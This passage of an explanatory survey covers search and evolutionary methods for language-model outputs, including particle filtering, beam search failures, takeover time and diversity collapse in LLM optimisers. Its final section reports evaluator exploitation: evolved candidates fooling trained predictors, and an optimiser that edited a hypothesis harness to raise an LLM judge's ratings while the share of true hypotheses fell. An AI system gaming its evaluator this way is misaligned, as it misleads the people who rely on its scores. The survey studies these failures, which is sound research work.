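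Yu, Li and Wang got better results by relying less on the scores, replacing the fixed cut-off with the random selection of soft best-of-n. On the two tests with a missing level, a temperature of 10 raised the success rate of individual selections by 11.2%. The value model estimates a probability, so its scores lie roughly between 0 and 1. At this temperature, the best possible score gets only about 11% more weight than the worst. Choosing almost at random therefore worked better than following the ranking. The gain was only 1.6% on GSM8K, where the value model was more reliable.

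Another remedy was to complete each partial solution once and score the completed version with the same value model. Its best gains were smaller, between 1.7% and 6.0%. Both remedies were tested on single selection steps, so the results don't show how many more problems a whole search would solve.

### Entropic particle filtering

Particle filtering selects partial solutions at random, but overconfident scores can still make it behave like beam search. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), Giannone, Xu and colleagues compared the scores of partial solutions 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) with their actual chance of ending correctly, on 128 MATH problems. Both process reward models they checked scored the partial solutions too high, and the weaker model's scores were further off.

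Collapse comes from differences between early scores that are larger than the evidence supports. Scores that are too high on average need not cause it, because doubling every score leaves the weights unchanged when weights are shares of the total. Evidence for this is that the weights in standard particle filtering quickly became uneven during the first 50 steps on AIME problems. Accuracy was higher when the effective sample size was higher, though easier problems could explain both.

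Their entropic particle filter flattens the weights when the effective sample size, ESS, is at most half of N. With rᵢ as the logarithm of particle i's score, the new weights are

wᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ), where 1/β = (N/ESS)(1 − t/T).

Here t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. The temperature, 1/β, is highest when the weights are uneven and the search has just begun. A tenth of the way through, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a temperature of 1.87, and the new weights are about 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. The effective sample size rises from 1.9 to 3.1, and the chance that a given low-scoring particle is dropped falls from 60% to 31%.

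The printed formula doesn't match its description. Giannone and colleagues write that β approaches 1 at the end of the search, which would restore the ordinary weights. But in the formula, the temperature goes to zero and β goes to infinity as t approaches T, so only the highest-scoring particle would survive. Their detailed algorithm avoids this by keeping the temperature at or above 1. The discrepancy doesn't affect their experiments, which used the correction only in the first half of the search. In that half, N/ESS is at least 2 and 1 − t/T is at least one half, so the temperature is already at least 1.

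Optionally, look-ahead generates one more step for each particle, scores it and multiplies the particle's weight by that score. The system then resamples and discards the extra step. Look-ahead can reveal a dead end one step earlier, but the same reward model scores both steps, so look-ahead doesn't correct a mistake the model makes on both.

The main tests paired two Qwen2.5 generators of different sizes with a process reward model of 7 billion parameters. The reward model also chose the final answer, and a program checked whether that answer was correct. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on 128 problems from each benchmark, including two harder collections, DeepMath and OmniMath.

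| Benchmark | 1.5B generator, standard | 1.5B generator, entropic | 7B generator, standard | 7B generator, entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 93.9% | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 66.3% | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| DeepMath | 22.5% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| OmniMath | 8.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.9% |

The only large gain was on MATH with the smaller generator. There was no meaningful gain on GSM8K, and best-of-n and the entropic filter both scored 10.4% on OmniMath with the smaller generator.

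Giannone and colleagues tested four generators on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams with 2 to 32 particles. In averages that give more weight to large budgets, the entropic filter led the standard one in all eight combinations of generator and exam, by 0.1 to 8.4 points. In averages that favour small budgets, it led in four and trailed in four. Yet when they discuss limitations, Giannone and colleagues describe the advantage as greatest at small budgets. The tables are easier to reconcile with the rule for applying the correction than with that description. With two particles, the effective sample size cannot be less than half of N, so the correction applies only if one particle has all the weight.

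The two largest gains need checking. The entropic filter's accuracies at the five budgets are identical for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 exam and Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 exam, which suggests a copying error. Each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run. The printed algorithms use independent draws for the standard filter and systematic resampling for the entropic one, so some of the improvement may come from systematic resampling.

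For the two generators with available averages that give more weight to large budgets, look-ahead raised those averages by between 0.3 and 3.8 points. With 32 particles and the 1.5B generator, the entropic filter took 37% longer than the standard one and 2.3 times as long as best-of-n with 32 candidates.

The entropic filter produced more varied answers on the 2025 exam, as measured by shared vocabulary and embedding distance, but neither measure reliably detects different mathematical approaches. The correction also responds only to sudden unevenness in the weights. It would not act in the earlier example of two approaches that score 0.6 and 0.5, because the effective sample size stays close to N even as one approach disappears.

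### Beam search can fail with exact scores

A better reward model would not prevent every failure. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which beam search scores each partial answer by its exact value, the average reward of all the ways the generator might finish it, and still discards the best answers.

Suppose an answer consists of 20 choices between 0 and 1, and the generator makes each choice at random. Every answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Through the first ten choices, a partial answer that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, the chance of ten zeros in a row. A partial answer that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512.

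After ten choices, 512 different partial answers start with 1, and all of them outscore every partial answer that starts with 0. Beam search that keeps 512 or fewer partial answers therefore discards all those that could lead to the best answers, and it returns an answer worth 1/512. With H choices, it must keep more than 2^(H/2 − 1) partial answers to avoid this. Best-of-n with 2,048 draws would find an answer worth 1 about 63% of the time.

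The search fails because it ranks partial answers by the average reward of their completions, although its goal is to find the completion with the highest reward. If it ranked them by the highest reward still attainable, beam search would succeed even if it kept only one partial answer at each step. That score is harder to learn, however, because developers usually train value models on the average result of sampled completions.

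Random selection also helps. If the system makes each choice with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the exact value, it starts with 0 a third of the time, and the later values then lead it to a reward of 1. The simple particle filter described earlier would do much worse because it counts the two-to-one lead of answers starting with 1 again at each of the first ten steps.

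### Separate subtrees

Diverse verifier tree search, which Beeching, Tunstall and Rush introduced in 2024, protects alternatives by dividing the budget among independent subtrees. It keeps the highest-scoring continuation within each subtree, so continuations in different subtrees don't compete.

Suppose 10% of first steps contain a mistake, and the reward model scores everything that follows from it above everything else. A beam search generates 32 first steps, keeps eight and then generates four continuations of each. There is a 97% chance that at least one first step contains the mistake, in which case continuations of the mistake will fill all eight places by the third selection. If the search instead uses eight separate subtrees with four first steps each, each subtree has a 66% chance of avoiding the mistake, so about five of the eight avoid it on average. Separate subtrees don't help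 if the mistake is so common that every subtree contains it, and they leave less of the search budget for each promising approach.

Published comparisons are too small to rank these methods. Giannone and colleagues list results from earlier work on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using a 7B generator specialised for mathematics. Diverse tree search solved six, beam search seven and standard particle filtering ten. In their own test with the 1.5B general-purpose generator, a related method solved seven problems with two trees, four with four trees and five with eight trees. The entropic filter solved six.

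### Backtracking

Backtracking lets a system undo a step when later evidence shows that the step was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use an example to show why this can be necessary. Suppose a generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and only strings without c are acceptable. A value model overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. A system that chooses each letter in proportion to these values will pick the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters this adds about 238 a's, almost five standard deviations, so the typical output is quite different from one chosen with exact values. Every string is still acceptable, so checking correctness would not reveal the change.

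In another example, the value model responds one step late. It gives every possible next step the same score, so the system has no basis for choosing among them. One step later, the scores show whether the choice was good, but a method that only moves forward can no longer use that information.

Their method, VGB, treats partial answers as points on a tree and moves between them at random:

1. With probability one half, stay at the current partial answer.
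2. Otherwise, choose between removing the last step and adding a new one. Removing it has a weight equal to the current answer's estimated value. Each possible new step has a weight equal to its probability under the generator times the estimated value of the longer answer.
3. Repeat, and return the answer once it is finished.

Overrating a partial answer makes moves both towards it and away from it more likely. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that these effects cancel for finished answers if every estimated value is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final reward is exact. With enough moves, the distribution of finished answers then comes as close as desired to the generator's own distribution reweighted by the reward. This preserves variety among answers with equal rewards, which beam search is not designed to do. In the proof, the computation required grows roughly with the cube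 of the number of steps.

The experiments are small. In one, a language model completed strings of balanced brackets, and no other step-by-step method in the comparison beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings. In another, a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for a short program. The lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target distribution better than those of the forward-only method, but the share of distinct test cases was nearly the same (37.4% against 37.0%).

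### Filtering on the generator's own confidence

A system can also use the generator's uncertainty as the score instead of a learned reward. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) give more weight to particles with low entropy, meaning that the generator concentrated its probability on a few possible next words. This avoids a reward model's errors but favours whatever is already most predictable to the generator.

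The method standardises the entropies at each step before computing the weights, so that one extreme value doesn't dominate. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign needed to favour low entropy.) But standardising can exaggerate small differences. If three of four particles tie and the fourth has slightly lower entropy, the fourth gets about three quarters of the weight, almost regardless of the gap's size.

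The main test used the hardest quarter of each AIME exam from 2024 to 2026, with a 4B generator and 16 particles. Compared with 16 independent attempts, average accuracy rose from 17.0% to 22.8% on the 2024 problems, from 4.9% to 8.3% on the 2025 problems, and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the 2026 problems. Majority-vote accuracy improved for 2024 and 2026 but stayed at 10.7% for 2025. The comparison doesn't include the filter's coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, so the higher averages could come from more copies of the same correct solutions, even if fewer problems were solved.

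A language model judge scored answers to difficult medical questions against experts' criteria. Filtering on entropy raised the average score by 8.7% over a single answer, while selecting the finished answer with the lowest entropy lowered it by 1.5%. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues attribute the drop to confident answers that omit some of what the experts required.

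## Why an evolving population settles early

A search among partial answers ends when the answers are finished. Evolutionary search makes finished answers the starting point for new ones, so selection can continue for hundreds of rounds. When a language model writes the variants, a round usually has four steps:

1. Pick parents from the population, with better odds for higher scores.
2. Show them to the language model, often with their scores and notes from earlier rounds, and ask for a changed or combined version.
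3. Score the new candidates with the evaluator.
4. Keep the best candidates, old or new, as the next population.

Selection removes kinds of solution, and only the language model can add new ones. The population narrows if selection works faster than the model produces useful alternatives. Researchers have studied selection and generation separately.

### Selection without variation

Suppose the population is very large and the search only copies its members. To fill each place in the next population, it draws s members at random and copies the best of them. By the same reasoning as for best-of-n, if a share Q of the population starts below some score, the share is Qˢ after one round and

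Q^(s^t)

after t rounds, as Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, showed in 1991. One round of best-of-n leaves a share of Qⁿ, so t rounds of best-of-s select exactly as strongly as one round of best-of-s^t. Ten rounds of best-of-2 match best-of-1,024, and ten rounds of best-of-3 match best-of-59,049.

Mild selection therefore has a large effect when it is repeated over many rounds. In the earlier example of two equally good kinds of story, one kind scored half a standard deviation higher on average. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the higher-scoring kind makes up about 84% of the population after ten rounds of best-of-2 and 92% after twenty.

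A new kind of solution has little time to improve before selection removes it. By the same formula, a member with a median score leaves an average of one copy after one round of best-of-2, half a copy after two, 0.06 after three and 0.0005 after four. In the paper aeroplane example, the first gliders would have about three rounds to produce better descendants before the darts replaced them.

### Copies in a finite population

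A real population contains a limited number of candidates. If it has 100 and the search makes no new variants, further rounds of selection can only make more copies of the best one. The takeover time is the number of rounds until those copies fill the population.

Goldberg and Deb estimate it from the formula above. With one best member among n, everything else has a share of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds that share is (1 − 1/n)^(s^t), and the takeover is all but complete when it reaches 1/n. Solving for t gives approximately

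t = (ln n + ln ln n)/ln s.

For best-of-2, this is about 9 rounds with 100 members and 24 with a million, so making the population 10,000 times larger adds only about 15 rounds.

The selection rule matters more than the population's size. The table applies their formulas to 100 members, counting 100 replacements as one round.

| How the search selects | Takeover time in rounds |
|---|---|
| Parents chosen in proportion to score | 460 |
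| Best-of-2 | 8.8 |
| Random parents, each new copy replaces the worst member | 4.6 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.7 |
| Parents favoured by rank, each new copy replaces the worst member | 2.3 |

The first row assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Takeover is slow in that case because the leading members soon have almost equal scores, and so almost equal chances of being selected. The other rules use only the order of the scores, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Replacing the worst member is a strong form of selection even when parents are chosen at random. Goldberg and Deb suspect that the resulting fast takeover causes premature convergence, and that this explains why one such system needed large or multiple populations.

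These formulas describe averages, and chance can change the outcome of a single run. With best-of-2, the best member has a 13% chance of never entering a tournament in the first round, in which case the search loses it. Many searches avoid this by always keeping the current best member.

Chance also removes members that are as good as the rest. Motoki's *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* reports that about 43% of a large population leaves no copy after one round of best-of-2 selection, and 50% after one round of best-of-3. But choosing parents entirely at random already loses 37%, because it picks some members several times and misses others.

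*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measures this effect by how long a population takes to become uniform when all scores are equal. With 100 members and purely random copying, all members descend from one original member after about 200 rounds on average. If the population starts evenly split between arch bridges and suspension bridges with identical scores, one of the two disappears after about 140 rounds. This is much slower than takeover under best-of-2, but it happens without any difference in score.

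One member's descendants can take over a population even when mutation keeps adding new candidates. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses a search that adds one mutated candidate at a time, on a test problem with two branches to climb. If the best member has a large enough lead, its descendants fill a population of μ members in roughly μ log μ steps, unless mutation first finds something equally good on the other branch. If the population settles on a branch that stops short of the best solution, the time needed to find that solution grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

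### Variation without selection

After a takeover, progress depends on how far the variants can move from their shared ancestor. Gurkan and colleagues' mutation experiment isolates this step because it involved no selection. Its programs controlled an agent on a grid, with commands such as turning left and tests such as whether a wall lies ahead. To compare the programs' structures, the researchers replaced specific commands and tests with blanks and kept the arrangement of conditions, loops and sequences.

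The earlier result that 87% of chains revisited known structures in over 93% of mutations comes from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, run on 150 chains of 300 mutations each, with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. The median language model chain contained about ten structures. The conventional operator, which inserts random code, averaged about 270 different programs and 143 structures per chain. Many language model chains ended up alternating between two programs.

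Part of this narrowness comes from the wording of the prompts. In 30 repeated chains, asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 52 programs but only 1.7 structures. A small change can reasonably leave the structure unchanged. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 269 programs and 140 structures, about as many as the conventional operator. Most wordings gave results much closer to those for "a small mutation". The effect of a wording was also hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, asking for an alternative version "with structural changes" led to 124 programs, while asking for a variant that introduces "a change to the existing structure" led to 28.

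Some of these differences are noise, because the wording comparison ran only one chain for each combination of prompt and starting program. The exploratory prompt's single chain from the medium-sized program produced only 162 programs, far below the prompt's later average from the same start.

The choice of model made a large difference too. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven model settings with four prompts each. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, more than the conventional operator's average. The two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. Each combination had only one chain, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the results show that a language model need not keep returning to familiar structures.

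The experiment did not score these programs, so the conventional operator's extra structures may have been mostly useless. It also does not show how mutation and selection interact. Selection might break a model's loops by rejecting the programs it keeps returning to, or reinforce the loops if those programs score well.

### Candidates and design principles

In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues examine complete searches, with both selection and variation. They distinguish a candidate, which is one concrete solution, from a design principle, which is the idea that a family of candidates shares. For example, processing a long list of stored values one at a time is one principle, and splitting the list into blocks, processing them in parallel and merging the results is another. Changing the block size gives a new candidate but not a new principle.

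A search can therefore keep producing new candidates while its principles stay the same. To tell whether this is harmful, Ran and colleagues check three conditions:

- The best result falls well short of a reference solution that others have already achieved.
- The best candidates rely on very few principles.
- The best result has almost stopped improving with at least 30% of the budget left.

A run that meets all three conditions strongly supports collapse. If the gap is large but evidence on the other two conditions is incomplete, the support is usually limited. Without a large gap, collapse is not established, no matter how narrow the search has become.

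The three tasks need different measures of narrowing. For molecules, the researchers compare scaffolds, the core ring structures left after removing side groups. For networks, they count the nodes that the search keeps using. GPU kernels are small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. A language model labels each kernel's route, meaning how it divides up the computation.

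| | Molecules | Residence-hall network | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | One molecule | Five of 217 nodes | One program |
| Aim | Combine five properties | Track the whole network's average state | Run quickly and correctly |
| Source of the score | Largely trained predictors | Exact calculation | Measured running time |
| Large gap | Score below 4.3, against a reference of 4.699 | At least twice the reference error | At least twice the expert kernel's time |
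| Narrow | At most 3 effective scaffolds | At most 32 effective nodes | At most 2 effective routes |
| Budget in evaluations | 5,000 | 10,850 | 200 |

The molecular score adds five terms, each between 0 and 1:

[1 − (SA − 1)/9] + (1 − DRD2) + QED + (1 − GSK3β) + JNK3.

SA estimates how hard the molecule is to make, and QED estimates how closely it resembles known drugs. The other three terms represent activity against proteins, which is wanted for JNK3 and unwanted for DRD2 and GSK3β. *Conformal Drug Property Prediction with Density Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes the standard JNK3 and GSK3β scores as classifiers trained on a database, and QED as computed. DRD2 is probably also a trained predictor, since the instructions in a later experiment refer to the unwanted activities as "probabilities". SA is normally a fixed formula.

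Predictors scored the molecules without any laboratory tests, so a gap of 0.6 points to the reference molecule is a difference in predicted quality. Part of the reference molecule's lead may come from errors in the predictors. The network and kernel tasks don't have this problem.

### How common collapse was

The searches used four methods that combine language models with evolutionary or related optimisation. The main method, ExLLM, evolves a population and keeps written notes on what has worked. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B each ran it on every task. 161 runs remained after excluding the control tasks and kernel runs with too few working programs.

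| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Residence-hall network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 161 | 89 | 37 | 35 |

The headline figure of 78.3% combines strong and limited support. The 55.3% with strong support is a better estimate of how often the problem occurred, because the limited group includes runs that were still improving late in the budget or had not narrowed.

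The verdicts also depend on the references and thresholds. The molecular and network references are the best results from 100 earlier runs, so an ordinary run would often fall short of them without being trapped. The allowance for a gap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the kernel task, 49 of the 82 ExLLM runs were strong cases, counting those with an older model. Requiring 20% of the budget to remain instead of 30% raises this to 55, and requiring 50% lowers it to 36. The exact percentage means little, but a large minority of runs still count as stuck under the strictest of these settings.

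A list of the best candidates can look narrow even if the search is still trying other ideas, but in most of the strong kernel cases the search itself had narrowed. When Ran and colleagues repeated the test with the 20 most recent working programs instead of the ten fastest, the number of strong cases fell only from 49 to 46.

### Variety on the surface

The molecular runs began with about 40 effective scaffolds among their 50 best candidates. With ExLLM and the four main models, they ended with an average of 1.2 to 2.6. A standard measure of molecular diversity, which compares small structural fragments, fell much less, from about 0.85 to between 0.46 and 0.59, so tracking that measure alone would understate the loss of scaffolds.

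The difference is clearer in an older model, GPT-4o. About 83% of its proposals, including invalid ones, did not repeat an earlier molecule, compared with 12% to 34% for the newer models. Yet in each of its five runs, the ten best molecules shared a single scaffold.

Kernels showed the same pattern. The ten fastest programs in a run used only 1.03 to 1.14 effective routes on average, depending on the model. For three of the four models, though, the text of these programs differed considerably, with an average distance of 0.55 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

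Scaffold counts can also overstate diversity. PiEvo, a method that maintains an explicit list of principles, kept about 31 effective scaffolds among its best molecules. But in one run, a single strategy based on large rings accounted for 90% of the last 1,000 attempts, and the best score stayed at 3.898. PiEvo revises its principles when results are unexpected. Poor but predictable results do not trigger a revision, so the method can continue with an unproductive idea.

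Notes kept during a search can also narrow it. In one network run, DeepSeek's notes required every candidate to come from a list of eight nodes. That allows only 56 sets of five, compared with 3.8 billion from the whole network. Claude Sonnet 5 recorded lists of trusted and banned nodes. These are selected examples, but they show how early successes can become rules for later proposals.

### Weak first attempts

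The kernel runs give some evidence about how alternatives get lost. Ran and colleagues found 186 cases where a new route appeared after a run's first one. In each case, they compared the new route's first program with the fastest program so far and counted how many more programs the search wrote using the new route.

| First program on the new route | Occasions | Median number of further programs | Never tried again |
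|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern was almost the same for routes that appeared with at least 50 evaluations left, so lack of time doesn't explain it. Dropping a weak route may often be sensible, but first attempts were a poor guide to the best routes. The expert's route appeared 18 times. Its first program was slower than the best so far in 16 of those cases, but the route later produced the run's fastest program in 11 of the 18.

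This matches what the calculation for a median newcomer predicts. But the study did not change the selection rule while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show how much of the neglect came from selection and how much from the language models' own preferences.

### Harmless convergence

Two control tasks show that narrowing and a long plateau are not enough to diagnose a failure. In the first, the search chose four nodes from a network of 62 dolphins, few enough that a computer could check every combination and find the exact optimum. The searches concentrated on a small pool of nodes and stopped improving early, but none of the 25 runs ended far from the optimum. PiEvo's five results were within 4.4% of the optimum, and one matched it.

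The other control was RMSNorm, a simple kernel. All 25 runs produced a kernel that took less than half the expert kernel's time, and 24 of them used at most two effective routes. A better route could still exist, but these results show no sign that narrowing hurt performance.

### Adding variety

The usual response to a stalled search is to make its proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on the molecular task, applying each from the start of a run. They generated a tenth of the proposals without using the parents, gave the model web and database search, raised the sampling temperature to make its word choices more random, or used two language models together. They also tested MCCE, a separate method that uses several models and trains one of them during the search.

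| Change | Runs | Strong support for collapse | Mean best score | Final effective scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 4.03 | 1.9 |
| Some proposals ignore parents | 20 | 14 | 4.05 | 2.4 |
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 4.11 | 4.7 |
| Higher temperature | 15 | 8 | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Two models | 5 | 4 | 4.17 | 1.3 |
| MCCE | 5 | 0 | 4.29 | 1.7 |

These changes helped a little. The share of runs with strong support for collapse fell from 80% of the ordinary runs to 54% of the 65 modified ones. Nine modified runs reached a score of 4.3, which none of the ordinary runs did, but only four passed 4.6. Some runs lacked strong support for collapse without doing well, because they improved slowly until late in the budget or never settled on anything.

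The apparent benefit of using two models may come from which models were chosen. The two-model test paired GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither is among the four models behind the first row. GPT-4o alone had a mean best score of 4.19, slightly higher than the pair's 4.17. MCCE had the best average, but it changes the whole method, so its result does not show that using several models caused the improvement.

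Nearly every version also ended with few scaffolds among its best molecules. Proposing more varied candidates does not keep a population varied if selection then discards the unusual ones. "Keeping several kinds of solution in a population" covers archives and islands, which change what the search keeps.

### Supplying a better principle

If a search is stuck because it lacks a good idea, giving it one should help. Ran and colleagues wrote hints that described the principle behind the reference solutions without revealing the solutions. For molecules, the hint recommended a particular family of compact structures. The table gives the average best score over five runs.

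| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

DeepSeek matched the reference score every time, even when the hint came late, so its earlier runs had stalled well below what the model could reach. Its best molecules still used only about two effective scaffolds, so it improved by moving to a better narrow region. Qwen ended with more effective scaffolds than before but a lower score. It also failed when given a hint from the start, so its earlier search history was not the only obstacle.

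On the residence-hall network, hints given after 40% of the budget was used lowered the average error by 53% for Qwen, 33% for DeepSeek and 27% for GPT-5.4, but not for Claude Sonnet 5. The models that benefited were different from those on the molecular task. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

For kernels, the researchers compared hints at three levels of detail. In the first, they only warned that searches often settle too early and asked for a fundamentally different approach. In the second, they named the expert's approach, and in the third, they also outlined how to implement it. Each run with a hint had a matching run without one. The table counts changes in speed of more than about 5%, and a typical gain above 1 means the hint made the best kernel faster.

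| Hint | From the start: faster / slower | Typical gain | After narrowing: faster / slower | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 28 / 12 | 1.17 | 12 / 10 | 1.11 |
| Named approach | 14 / 21 | 0.83 | 13 / 9 | 1.01 |
| Approach and outline | 20 / 15 | 1.07 | 16 / 8 | 0.99 |

The general warning did best on average at both times, though the evidence is modest. If hints made no difference, a split as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 2% of the time in any one comparison, and there were six comparisons. Naming the expert's approach from the start slowed more kernels than it sped up. The models could adopt that approach and still write slow programs.

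## How an evaluator's errors spread through a population

A population can settle on solutions that the evaluator scores too highly. One candidate happens to contain a feature that the evaluator overrates. It outscores the others and becomes a parent, and its descendants keep the feature. Within a few rounds, most of the population may share it.

### Inherited errors

In best-of-n, candidates are drawn independently, so an error exploited by one does not spread to the others. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in the evaluator and gets the top score. Among 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one does so, in which case best-of-n returns it. Someone who notices the fault can discard that candidate, and nearly all the others are unaffected. An evolutionary search that tries 1,000 candidates may be about as likely to find the exploit, but it then builds new candidates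 from the one that uses it. If someone discards the winner, the runner-up probably exploits the same fault.

How far an exploit spreads depends on how often offspring keep it. Under best-of-2 selection, if a share x of a large population has a top-scoring exploit, a share 1 − (1 − x)² of the chosen parents has it. If a fraction h of their offspring keep it, its share in the next generation is h(1 − (1 − x)²). A rare exploit spreads when h is above one half, and its share settles at 2 − 1/h, which is 33% for h = 0.6 and 89% for h = 0.9. A search that always keeps its best member retains the exploit even when h is one half or less.

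Inheritance also makes complicated exploits easier to reach. Suppose an exploit needs three changes, and each appears in 1% of new candidates. About one in a million independently drawn candidates has all three. If each change raises the score by itself and offspring keep their parent's changes, a search that builds on its best candidate collects all three in about 180 attempts on average.

For the same reason, the earlier limit of np on the risk from best-of-n does not apply to an evolving population. Once a parent has a flaw, the flaw becomes far more common, so its frequency in fresh outputs is a poor predictor of the final risk.

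Exploits can also spread through the prompt. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) included the three highest-scoring programs in each prompt when they ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve. If one of those programs contains an exploit, the language model can copy it into a candidate whose parent did not have it.

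### Trained predictors

In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem using green fluorescent protein, whose variants other researchers had already measured. They trained a predictor on sequences close to the natural one and used it to guide a search over a wider range. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, their predicted score rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The paper gives the experiment one paragraph and does not report how the predictor worked or how many searches the result covers, so the experiment illustrates the failure but does not show how common it is.

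The problem is older than language models. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images to raise the confidence of image classifiers. Many of the images looked like noise or abstract patterns to people, yet the classifiers assigned them to familiar categories with over 99% confidence. They then retrained classifiers with such images as an extra category, but for handwritten digits, evolution soon found new images that fooled the retrained classifier.

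Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues found a similar gap in chemistry in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2019). They optimised molecules against a trained predictor of biological activity and also scored them with control predictors, one of which was trained on a separate part of the data. The optimised score rose above the control scores, which shows that part of the gain was specific to one predictor. It does not show that the molecules were inactive, because the controls were also trained predictors.

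### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no measurements to train on, so developers let a language model judge the candidates. The evidence is mixed on whether evolution under such a judge produces real improvement.

The clearest failure comes from *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026). Yang and Shi asked language models for hypotheses about how design choices affect neural networks. They used two benchmarks with complete tables of results, so a program could check every hypothesis exactly. An optimiser evolved the harness, which is the instructions and procedure around the language model, over three rounds of three candidates each. It edited the harness to raise a judge's ratings for novelty and quality.

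Yang and Shi then tested the evolved harness with three language models on both benchmarks. The share of true hypotheses fell from 69–90% when the models answered directly to 26–43% with the evolved harness. The judge's combined rating, on a scale from 2 to 20, rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points in the five cases it rated.

Part of the drop came from an instruction in the evolved harness that banned the two types of hypothesis that were most often true, "because experts find them obvious". On the benchmark used for the evolution, only 6.7% of all possible hypotheses of the permitted type are true, but they made up 74% of one model's answers with the harness, up from 3% when it answered directly. The direct answers included too few hypotheses of that type to show whether the harness also chose worse ones. On the other benchmark, the ban explains little of the drop, because even hypotheses of the permitted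 type were true only 35% to 43% of the time with the harness, compared with 80% to 96% when the models answered directly.

A second judge from another company might have revealed the problem. In all six comparisons, it rated the evolved harness's hypotheses higher for novelty but lower for quality, so its total score hardly changed. When the optimiser instead used an exact score, the number of true hypotheses that other models doubted, one of its two runs produced a harness that raised the share of true hypotheses from 79% to 83% in new tests. However, Yang and Shi had selected that harness from 19 evaluations before confirming it, and they evolved only one harness for the first judge, so neither result shows what usually happens.

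Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, report better results with a judge fitted to true rewards than with one that followed a fixed rubric. The fitted judge was a program that combined fixed calculations with a language model's assessment. They evolved it to predict the rewards of shopping agents that bought clothes in a simulated online shop. They then froze it and used it, without access to the true rewards, to evolve agents that bought other goods.

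Each condition had five runs of 40 rounds. Evolution started from a basic agent with a true reward of about 0.31 and reached 0.78 under the fitted judge, 0.70 under the fixed rubric, and 0.61 when the language model that proposed the changes also scored them. The three conditions ranked in the same order on new shopping tasks, so selection by even the imperfect judges led to real improvement.

The experiment also shows that a judge's errors do most of their harm during the search rather than in the final selection. If Teng and colleagues had picked the truly best program from each search under the fixed rubric, average reward would have risen only from 0.697 to about 0.705, closing about a tenth of the gap to the fitted judge. The rest of the gap came from the programs themselves, because the judge's scores and comments had shaped each generation. In best-of-n, by contrast, the evaluator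 affects only the final choice, so a perfect choice would remove the effect of all its errors.

A control task measured the effect of a judge's errors more directly. Agents had to push a block onto a target, and the fitted judge recovered the exact scoring rule from the block's position. Evolution from a basic agent reached 77% coverage of the target with the fitted judge and 62% with the fixed rubric. The fitted judge picked the best program in every run, so it did not cause the 23% shortfall from full coverage.

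The fitted judge's results only partly support using language models as judges. On the shopping tasks, a version without the language model's assessment predicted rewards at least as accurately, so much of the improvement came from ordinary code. The judge was also trained on true rewards, and the rule for success was the same for clothes as for other goods.

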